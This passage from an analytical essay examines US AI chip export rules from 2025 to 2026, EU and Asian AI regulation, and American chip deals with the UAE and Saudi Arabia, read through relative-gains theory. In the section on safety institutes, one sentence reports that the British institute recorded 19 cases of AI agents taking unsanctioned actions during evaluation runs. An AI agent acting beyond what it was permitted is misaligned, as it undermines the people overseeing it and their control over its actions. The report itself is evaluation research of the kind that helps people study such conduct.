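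The rule's text gives little reason to think BIS was trying to restrict the closest allies. The condition applied only to companies that wanted the single worldwide approval, which they needed mainly for the middle group. An American company that built only in favored countries could use the license exception there, and could put 90 percent of its chips in Germany. German companies could also buy as many chips as they liked for their own use at home.

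The limit was probably not tight either. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so a typical American company would have met the requirement without moving anything.

BIS justified its limits on foreign clusters partly by arguing that exporting the most advanced models, or the means to make them, to *any* foreign destination raised the risk of theft or diversion, even if the destination was an ally with strong export controls. It also called American technological leadership a national security interest in its own right, without saying over which countries. The limits are thus decent evidence that Washington wanted the United States to remain the main home of the industry, but weak evidence that it feared what Germany or Japan would gain.

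### A divided European Union

The rule put ten EU members in the favored group and seventeen in the middle one. The European Commission objected the day the White House announced it. According to Notes from Poland, the Commission was concerned about the restrictions on "selected EU member states and their companies" and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

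The split was a practical problem for the EU because goods and services are supposed to move freely among its members. Under the rule, a German company could have bought chips without a license but would have needed American permission to resell them to a Polish one. A Polish company could not have avoided the restrictions by opening a subsidiary in Berlin, since BIS went by the location of the parent company's headquarters. A German cloud company could have rented computing power to Polish customers, but not enough to train a model above the threshold.

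Poland's objection is hard to explain by any immediate loss. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital affairs minister, told Polish radio that the country was using less than 10 percent of its new limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents. If that use doubled every year, Poland would need more than three years to reach the limit, and the cap ran only to 2027. Standerski accepted that the cap would not hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026, but he thought it would be a problem in the long term. The Polish embassy in Washington asked for an explanation.

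The Polish government did have a reason to mind the ranking itself. The rule came days after the digital affairs minister had promised that Poland would become a European leader in building "AI factories", and the government was putting money into a Polish language model. An investor choosing between sites near Poznań and Berlin would have preferred the German site because Germany had no cap, even if Poland's cap would have had no effect for years. Poland's complaint was therefore partly about its position relative to Germany and the other favored members, much like the earlier dispute within the EC over VAT. Poland did not object to what the United States would gain from selling it chips.

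Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Switzerland also objected to being placed in the middle group. The three Baltic states, NATO members that border Russia, had even less reason than Poland to expect a shortage. The cap was the same for every country, so Estonia, with 1.4 million people, could have licensed as many chips as India, with 1.4 billion. The Baltic governments probably minded the insult of being listed as a diversion risk more than the cap itself. Switzerland had more use for the chips. Its national supercomputing center had opened a machine with more than 10,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips in 2024, although BIS did not count chips shipped before 2025 toward the cap.

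### Leakage, leadership and the critics' replies

BIS said it was controlling sales outside China mainly to keep chips from being diverted there. Reports had identified Chinese companies that used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips they could not get at home. BIS was even more worried about model weights, because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It feared that Chinese forces would use advanced models for military planning and that terrorists might use them to make weapons.

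However, a national cap is an odd way to stop smuggling. A smuggler in a middle-group country could have worked within the cap, or even with a few orders of 1,700 chips, while a legitimate Polish data center with 60,000 chips would have exceeded it. The cap makes more sense as pressure on companies to accept inspections, which do address leakage. This reading also fits Washington's offer to double the cap for governments that promised to protect the chips, without asking for money or a share of the profits.

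But a government worried only about leakage should have dropped the cap once it was satisfied with a country's promises, whereas BIS offered at most to double it. The second criterion for the favored group also had little to do with smuggling. A small ally with excellent customs officers could have failed it because too few of its companies were able to use advanced AI.

The critics mostly attacked the argument about leadership. Jeffrey Bean, a technology-policy analyst, wrote when the caps leaked that the United States might lose its lead because of them. Nvidia and Microsoft warned that capped countries would turn to other suppliers, and eventually to Chinese ones. In early 2025 that danger was still mostly in the future, since Chinese companies could not make enough advanced chips even for China. But the caps were supposed to last for years, and a country planning its data centers for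 2030 would have taken the warning seriously.

Both sides in Washington wanted American leadership in AI, but they disagreed about whether it depended on keeping the largest computing clusters in a few countries or on selling chips to as many countries as possible. American chip companies had an obvious interest in wider sales. That doesn't make the argument for wider sales wrong, but it makes the rule's later withdrawal harder to interpret as a change of mind about allies.

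### The withdrawal and the gap it left

On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." It told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

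Poland and the other capped allies gave nothing in return for the lifting of the caps. If Washington had imposed the caps because it feared these allies' gains, we would expect it to have asked for something in exchange, as Tucker's compensation principle implies. A new president and lobbying by American companies explain the timing better, and a policy change after an election usually points to domestic interests. The administration did start asking other governments for investment and purchases that year, but in separate talks.

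The promised replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, BIS made it easier to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review.

The Federal Register text limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. If Nvidia sold 600,000 units of a chip in the United States, it could sell up to 300,000 in China, six times the cap that BIS had set for Poland. Like the requirement to keep half at home, this rule limits a share, but its purpose is easier to see because China is a rival.

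Sellers also had to show that exports to China would not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The conditions gave no such protection to buyers in allied countries, so a Polish or Japanese company waiting for chips could see them go to China first. This favored American buyers, although BIS may not have considered buyers elsewhere.

Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, including their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Germany. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that the 2025 rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, out of its original section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it became unclear whether the requirement still applied.

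BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, said that it did. China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls. Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) reports that trade lawyers saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction.

The guidance covered Chinese companies that bought chips abroad but not those that rented them. A Chinese developer could still train a model in a Malaysian data center if someone else owned the hardware, and by 2026 many were doing so.

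### Who needs a license since November 2026

BIS addressed the renting in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. In its press release, BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). It also said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The rule appeared just as President Trump was leaving for China to meet President Xi Jinping (The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips*, 2026).

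Sellers now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, counted across all data centers that work as one system. The rule applies worldwide, so a French or Japanese operator with Chinese customers also has to check whether it meets the threshold. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license.

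The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to five more countries (Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that they presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule repeals most of the January 2025 rule, including the control on model weights. By then the US government had dealt with some American models by other means, including a June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

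The risk of chips leaking to China explains the choice of countries much better than it explained the 2025 caps. Poland, the Baltic states and Switzerland are exempt from the licenses, while the new list includes Malaysia, whose records of server trade differ widely from China's. Johnson also cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company building a large data center in Malaysia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Brazil is a less obvious choice, but it and Indonesia belong to BRICS, as does China, so Gowa's point about partners that might change sides could also apply.

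Singapore replied on the day BIS released the rule. Its government called the country a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The government was also studying the rule's effect on data centers. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, thought the crackdown could end the region's data-center boom.

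The rule favors American companies in the five countries. Sellers do not need a license for a buyer or end user with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States, if the buyer qualifies and the seller reports the transaction. Morrison Foerster mentions no such exclusion for companies from allied countries, so a Japanese, Korean or European company that wants chips for a data center in Malaysia would need a license, just as a Malaysian company would.

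| Buyer | January 2025 rule, never enforced | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | License within the national cap, or national approval | No license |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | License within the national cap, or national approval | License |
| Japanese company in Malaysia | One worldwide approval, with limits on location | License |
| American company in Malaysia | One worldwide approval, with limits on location and half kept at home | No license if it qualifies |

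The table leaves out small orders and data centers with many Chinese customers. Under the rules as written, the Japanese company's position in Malaysia has worsened compared with its American competitor's. Both could have applied for the same approval under the 2025 rule, with stricter conditions for the American company. Now the American company can have its chips shipped while the Japanese one waits for an answer from BIS. Waiting is expensive in this business, judging by the Carnegie Endowment's estimate for American data centers.

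American end users also qualify, so allied operators may be able to avoid the license requirement. If a Japanese company can get chips for its Malaysian data center without a license when the customer is American, it has a reason to prefer American customers to Japanese or Malaysian ones.

The risk of leakage can justify some of this difference. BIS can fine an American parent company and search its records, but would need the Japanese government's help to do the same to a Japanese one. Yet less than two years earlier, BIS had judged companies from Japan, South Korea and ten EU countries safe enough to apply for approval to build almost anywhere, with the same vetting as American companies. Nothing in their record since then obviously explains the change.

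The exclusion is a home preference, and American cloud companies are its clearest beneficiaries. An official who feared Japan's gains would also have liked it, but probably would not have confined it to five countries or let Japanese companies buy as many chips as they want in Japan. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and allied governments could test its motives by asking for the same exclusion in return for enforcing the same checks on customers. BIS accepted a similar bargain on chip equipment in December 2024. If it refused one here, leakage would no longer be a sufficient explanation.

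## AI regulation as a dispute over who bears the costs, from February 2025

The allies also disagree about the rules for selling AI models. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, dozens of countries, including France, India and China, signed a statement promising "open," "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The United States and Britain did not sign it, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

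The two refusals had little in common. The British minister Twycross (2025) wrote to a member of the House of Lords that Britain agreed with much of the text but found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. Britain did sign the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The American government gave no reason, though RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* mentions wide speculation that Washington disliked the wording on diversity and inclusion.

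The statement was non-binding and allocated no money, so the refusals are weak evidence of fear of an ally's gains. A year later, the United States endorsed another non-binding declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi.

Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris is better evidence of what Washington wanted. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off" and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. His examples were two older EU laws: the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content, and the General Data Protection Regulation.

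Vance argued mostly about absolute gains, saying that such rules hurt Europeans as well as Americans. But he also appealed to relative position when he promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States, with American chips, to protect "America's advantage." Still, the only rivals he warned about were authoritarian governments, and he invited the Europeans to be partners. President Macron also wanted less red tape, according to DW, but still made a case for regulation.

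### What three laws require of developers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers of these models must document how they built them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

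The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold now under review. The developer of such a model must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

These duties fall mostly on American companies. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably passed the threshold. American companies developed 26 of them, Chinese companies 4, France's Mistral 2 and Saudi Arabia's Aramco 1.

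Developers have had to comply since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion.

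The €15 million figure applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. A European startup with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined 15 percent of its turnover, five times Alphabet's maximum rate. Although American companies face the largest possible fines, European companies may well face the ones that most endanger the company fined.

South Korea and Japan have passed much lighter laws.

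| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data; more above 10^25 operations | Telling users about AI and labeling its output; risk management above 10^26 operations | Trying to cooperate with government policy |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None |
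| Status | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | In force since January 22, 2026, with no fines for at least a year | Fully in force since September 1, 2025 |

Of the models for which Epoch AI estimated a figure, only xAI's Grok-3 clearly exceeded the Korean threshold, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may have too. Both models are American. Korea also requires large foreign AI companies without an office in the country to appoint a local representative, and the EU has a similar rule. These requirements apply only to foreign companies, but they mainly give the regulator someone to contact. Japan's government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies responsible, but it relies on their cooperation.

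A $20,000 fine would hardly affect a large AI company, so if the dispute is about costs, Washington has much more reason to object to the European law than to the Korean or Japanese one.

### Equal rules and unequal costs

A Commission spokesperson quoted by TechInformed defended the EU's technology rules by saying they "apply equally and fairly to all companies." The AI Act's text supports this. Its threshold depends on computing power, not nationality, and Mistral has to meet the same requirements as OpenAI. The law does not reserve any part of the market for European developers or give them an easier route into it.

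American critics reply that the same rules can have very unequal effects. If compliance cost €10 million for each model on Epoch AI's list, American companies would pay €260 million and Mistral €20 million. The Commission would also gain the right to examine American companies' most valuable products, while Washington would gain hardly any comparable power over European ones. The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so it would rise with a company's American sales as well as its European ones.

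However, unequal costs are weak evidence that regulators intended them. Any rule about a product costs the most for the country that makes it. A safety standard for extreme-ultraviolet scanners would fall entirely on the Netherlands, regardless of who wrote it or why.

Most American companies appear able to accept the rules. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, along with Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricted innovation.

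Companies that signed the EU code of practice did not necessarily like it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But Meta refused to sign and was not shut out of the European market, so a company that disliked the code could also refuse.

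The complaint that Europe is taking American revenue applies better to digital services taxes than to the AI Act, which brings in money only when a company breaks the law. France, for example, charges a 3 percent tax on certain digital revenue from companies that earn more than €750 million of it worldwide and €25 million in France, most of which are American.

### American threats

Ten days after Vance's speech, President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American companies. In August 2025, days after the EU–US trade statement, he threatened such countries with additional tariffs and with restrictions on exports of American technology and chips. The threat over chips gave allies a new reason to worry about depending on American chips, because it linked their supply to a dispute unrelated to smuggling to China.

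In December 2025, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, named nine European companies that could face American fees or restrictions: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Greer's office complained about European lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives in general, so the AI Act was at most one of several grievances. Bloomberg Government's *US Threatens to Retaliate Against EU Firms Over Digital Tax* (2025) described the threat as a response to efforts to tax American technology companies. The EU had also recently fined X under the Digital Services Act and Google under competition law.

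The terms of the threat against Mistral suggest that the US was more concerned with Google's costs than with Mistral's progress. Tucker's model predicts that a leading state will resist a partner that is catching up, and Mistral was the leading European developer of general-purpose models, though it had far less American business to lose than SAP or Siemens. A US official who feared European progress in AI would have chosen it first. However, Fortune (2025) quotes Greer's office as saying that it would act if the EU insisted on continuing its discriminatory measures. A government that mainly wanted to hold Mistral back would have little reason to offer to leave it alone in return for lower costs for Google.

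Greer also promised the same response to any other country that adopted an "EU-style strategy." This was a warning to South Korea, among others, because its lawmakers had proposed rules for large online platforms similar to the EU's. In a joint statement with the United States the month before, South Korea had promised that its laws on digital services, including platforms, would not discriminate against American companies. The promise would protect Google's sales in Korea but do little to slow Korean AI. The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 as planned, though with the delay in fines, which Korean startups had wanted too.

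Washington pressed the two allies hardest over taxes and platform rules, which cost American companies money immediately. A state that didn't care about relative gains, with a sensitivity coefficient of zero, would do the same. Washington had little to object to in Japan, whose AI law has no fines.

### Why the EU delayed its rules

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, due in August 2026, now apply from December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices apply from August 2028, a year later than planned.

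The timing and some direct evidence suggest that American pressure may have worked. A senior EU official told the Financial Times in November 2025 that Brussels had been discussing adjustments to the AI Act with the Trump administration. American companies had also lobbied for a delay.

The campaign for simpler EU rules began before Trump returned to office. The Council of the EU traces it to October 2024, when European leaders called for action on reports by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta about Europe's economic weakness. In November 2024 they called for a "simplification revolution" across EU law. The ten packages that followed covered farming, chemicals and defense as well as digital rules.

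European companies made much the same demands as American ones. In July 2025, executives from more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The European Commission refused at first. France and Germany then called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules the day before the Commission proposed its amendments. There were also practical reasons for a delay. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and the Commission said that consultations throughout 2025 had revealed problems with putting the law into practice.

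The EU's choice of which rules to delay suggests that American pressure did not shape the Omnibus, and it is better evidence than the timing. If American pressure had shaped it, we would expect relief for developers of general-purpose models, most of them American. Their duties stayed in place, and the Commission received its power to impose fines on schedule. The EU delayed the high-risk rules, which affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers. Lawmakers also exempted machinery from the direct application of the AI Act, which helps an industry in which Germany is especially strong.

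The Omnibus strengthened the Commission in one respect, by clarifying the powers of its enforcement body, the AI Office, to supervise AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. ChatGPT and Gemini fit that description better than most European products do.

Domestic interests explain the result more simply than a European attempt to narrow the gap with the United States, because manufacturers are a much larger part of the European economy than AI developers. The delay for high-risk systems helped many European companies, and the rules for American developers stayed in place. But the EU also kept the duties on Mistral, a French developer that had asked for relief, and American companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe received the same delay as European ones.

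The relief may also be smaller than it looks. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had only gained more time. If so, a year and a half of American threats achieved little.

American pressure may still affect how strictly the Commission enforces the law. The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In October 2026 the Commission was still drafting the procedure for fines. Under the draft, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Commission could therefore postpone a fine on an American company until relations with Washington improved.

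### A common standard or separate ones

Much of this dispute fits Krasner's account of states that agree on the value of common rules but disagree about which to adopt. Suppose the United States would gain 8 and the EU 5 if both had light rules, while the United States would gain 5 and the EU 8 if both had strict ones. If they kept separate rules, companies would have to meet both sets, and each side would gain only 3. Both sides would prefer either common standard to none, but each would fight for the one that benefits it more.

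A fairly small concern with relative gains would change this. Under strict common rules, the United States would gain 5 but fall 3 behind the EU, an outcome worth 5 − 3k to Washington if k is the weight it puts on the gap. Separate rules would be worth 3, so Washington would reject the strict standard if k were above about 0.67. The EU would reject the light standard above the same threshold. A compromise that gave each side 6.5 would be better for both than separate rules at any k, so if they kept refusing an even compromise, that would suggest some other obstacle.

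Both sides have used the methods Krasner describes. The EU acted first and left others to adjust, while the United States made threats on a separate issue, trade. When Vance invited other countries to follow the American model, he was also proposing a common standard, although a very light one.

The allies may not need a common standard. Schwab and colleagues review an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and simply give European customers more documentation, because most of the expense is in building the model. If so, AI rules are more like Krasner's case of satellites, where states could act separately, than the radio spectrum, where they could not.

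For frontier models, however, safety requirements may force changes to the model itself. Schwab and colleagues also cite the opposing view that the entire code of practice applies at the model level. A developer that signs it would then find it cheaper to follow the code worldwide than to build a separate European model. Brussels would then influence the models that Americans use at home, and Washington would have reason to object even if compliance cost nothing. This dispute is about control, so it would continue even if the European developer Mistral went out of business.

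Washington's advice to Europe is also hard to reconcile with fear of European gains. Vance told the Europeans that tighter rules would be a terrible mistake for their own countries. If Washington wanted Europe to stay behind, it would have some reason to keep quiet while Europe burdened its own companies. Lighter rules would help American companies in Europe, but they would also help Mistral.

### The network of safety institutes

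Several allied governments had set up institutes to test AI models for dangerous abilities. An international network of these institutes met for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network let the allies cooperate on safety without agreeing on regulation.

The dispute over rules changed the purpose of some AI safety institutes. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Besides testing models, the new center was to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. The institutes' international network later also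 dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The technical work continued. In July 2025, members of the network published results from a joint exercise in testing AI agents. That year, the American and British institutes also tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic for security flaws. A year later, the British institute reported 19 cases in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions during ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

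This kind of cooperation produces little that states have to divide among themselves. If the British institute finds a better way to test whether a model can help build a weapon, the Americans can use the method without making it less useful to the British. The work is also cheap compared with data centers, and it leaves decisions about models to others. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on their findings.

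Unlike its British and Japanese counterparts, the EU's AI Office belongs to an authority that can fine developers. If American officials helped it find a flaw in an American model, they might also supply evidence for a fine worth billions of dollars. Washington therefore has a reason to share less information with Brussels than with London or Tokyo, even if it does not mind how much Europe gains from AI.

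## Data-center deals with the Gulf states, from May 2025

In 2025, while Washington was threatening Europe over taxes and regulation, it offered two Gulf partners the chips for some of the largest data centers in the world. On May 15, two days after BIS withdrew the three-tier rule, President Trump attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of a five-gigawatt AI campus, the largest outside the United States. Washington had restricted the UAE's purchases of advanced chips since 2023, fearing they would end up in China.

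The United States and the UAE signed less than newspapers reported. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the agreement commits the UAE to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as" those in the UAE. The UAE also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The agreement supports an earlier Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

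The US Department of Commerce announced the plans for the campus in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The builder is G42, an Emirati AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother. American companies will operate the data centers, and only the big American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers may use the computing power. G42 will build the first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025).

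The best-known figure for the UAE deal, 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, comes from unnamed sources. Malay Mail (2025) carried a Reuters report on a preliminary agreement that would run at least through 2027 and perhaps to 2030. G42 would get 20 percent of the chips and American companies the rest. For each facility G42 built at home, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* noted that the official statements did not mention the 500,000 figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis called it a guaranteed quota in *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, but by October press reports described a plan to approve up to 500,000 chips a year, which is a maximum rather than a guarantee.

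An estimate in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* implies that a year's delivery of 500,000 chips would need about 970 megawatts, so five years of deliveries would fill the five-gigawatt campus. If the deal ended in 2027, about two-fifths of the campus would be empty.

The Saudi deals had looser terms. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) lists $20 billion from the Saudi company DataVolt for data centers and energy in the United States, and $80 billion of technology investment in both countries by DataVolt and several American companies. It mentions no requirement to match Saudi data centers with American ones. Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, separately agreed to buy chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Its first Nvidia order was for 18,000 chips,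 according to SemiAnalysis.

### Who gains more in Abu Dhabi

Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) put G42's share over the life of the deal at 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three to five times what the withdrawn rule would have allowed an approved Emirati company by 2027. If that is a fifth of the total, the campus would receive at least 5 million. Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million and Epoch AI's national shares imply about 12.3 million for the United States and about 3.1 million for all other countries except China. On these figures, the UAE alone would have more than all of America's allies together, though the comparison depends heavily on what one counts.

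The table adds 5 million H100-equivalents in the UAE to the current world total and, except in the first row, another 5 million at matching sites in the United States. It shows how much the choice of measure matters and is not a forecast, since it holds everyone else's capacity constant.

| What one counts | American share of the world total | Emirati share |
|---|---|---|
| Location, if the UAE builds no matching sites | 56 percent | 23 percent |
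| Location, with matching sites | 64 percent | 18 percent |
| Companies that receive the chips, with matching sites counted as American | 79 percent | 4 percent |
| The same, with matching sites counted as Emirati | 60 percent | 22 percent |

The United States starts with a 72 percent share. If chips are counted by location, that share falls even if the UAE matches every chip, because adding the same number to both sides increases the smaller side by a larger proportion. If they are counted by the companies that receive them, the American share rises to 79 percent. The second result depends on who owns the matching sites. The signed agreement leaves this open, since the UAE may build them itself or only lend the money.

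Revenue is harder to divide because the announcements give no prices or rents. American suppliers get paid first. The first gigawatt will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). If two-thirds of that went to Nvidia and other American suppliers, they would receive $20 billion before the cluster served any customers. G42 would need years of rent to recover its spending.

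Emirati firms may be able to use far more than G42's fifth of the chips, because they can also rent from the American operators. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the first gigawatt could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. But in a dispute, Washington could order Oracle or Microsoft to stop serving Emirati firms, leaving them with only G42's chips. Even those may partly serve Americans, since G42 (2025), on receiving its first license, described Stargate UAE as a cluster it was building *for* OpenAI.

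### From licenses to deliveries

Chip exports to the UAE were slow. In October 2025 the Commerce Department licensed several billion dollars' worth, but none for G42. The UAE was to match its chip imports dollar for dollar with investment in the United States, and according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), the department issued the licenses only after the UAE had made concrete plans for that investment.

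On November 19, 2025, the US Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). That was about a third of what G42 had expected in one year, and about 6 percent of the 600,000 chips that Humain had said it would install over three years. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

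G42 had started preparing for such requirements earlier, removing Huawei equipment in return for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. In May 2025 Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, set out a "Regulated Technology Environment" with audits and outside checks (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025). The system was running by spring 2026, when the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance," according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

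Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025. The UAE's first batch arrived in May 2026, a year after the announcement, and the ambassador did not say how many chips it included, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped requiring licenses for chip exports to named buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the country's government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The rule sets no limit on how many chips they may buy. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives two main reasons for the change, the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for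 Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The status dates from 2024 and provides for closer military cooperation. Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status with AI Chip Access Limited* (2026) explains that the status does not itself authorize any exports.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says the change puts the UAE in the same category as longstanding NATO allies. This is true of the country's formal group but not of most Emirati companies. In most allied countries, BIS enforces the license requirement only against Chinese and other embargoed companies, whereas an unlisted Emirati company still needs a license. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes that Washington trusts particular companies rather than the state.

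BIS's approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless both have become American companies by then or BIS approves them again. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. BIS's approval of Emirati government agencies has no expiry date, so the state can keep buying chips for its own use whoever owns G42.

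The demand for American ownership goes beyond what is needed to prevent leakage, since inspectors could also check an Emirati company. American ownership would make the company easier to investigate and punish. It would also make the Emirati fifth of the chips American-owned, at least on paper, and send most of G42's profits to American shareholders.

### Data centers in a war

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, changed the value of the UAE's deal. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, which is near an air base with American troops. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again.

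Emirati officials are now revising the plan, according to The Straits Times. The first phase would go ahead with more protection, but the rest of the campus would become a network of sites across the country, some underground and the most sensitive perhaps inside mountains. The designers are also adding air defenses. G42 said the work was progressing as planned, and in September the first 200 megawatts were still due by the end of the year. An Nvidia executive said the company remained committed to the region, according to *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026). Humain still plans more than 6 gigawatts and was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026).

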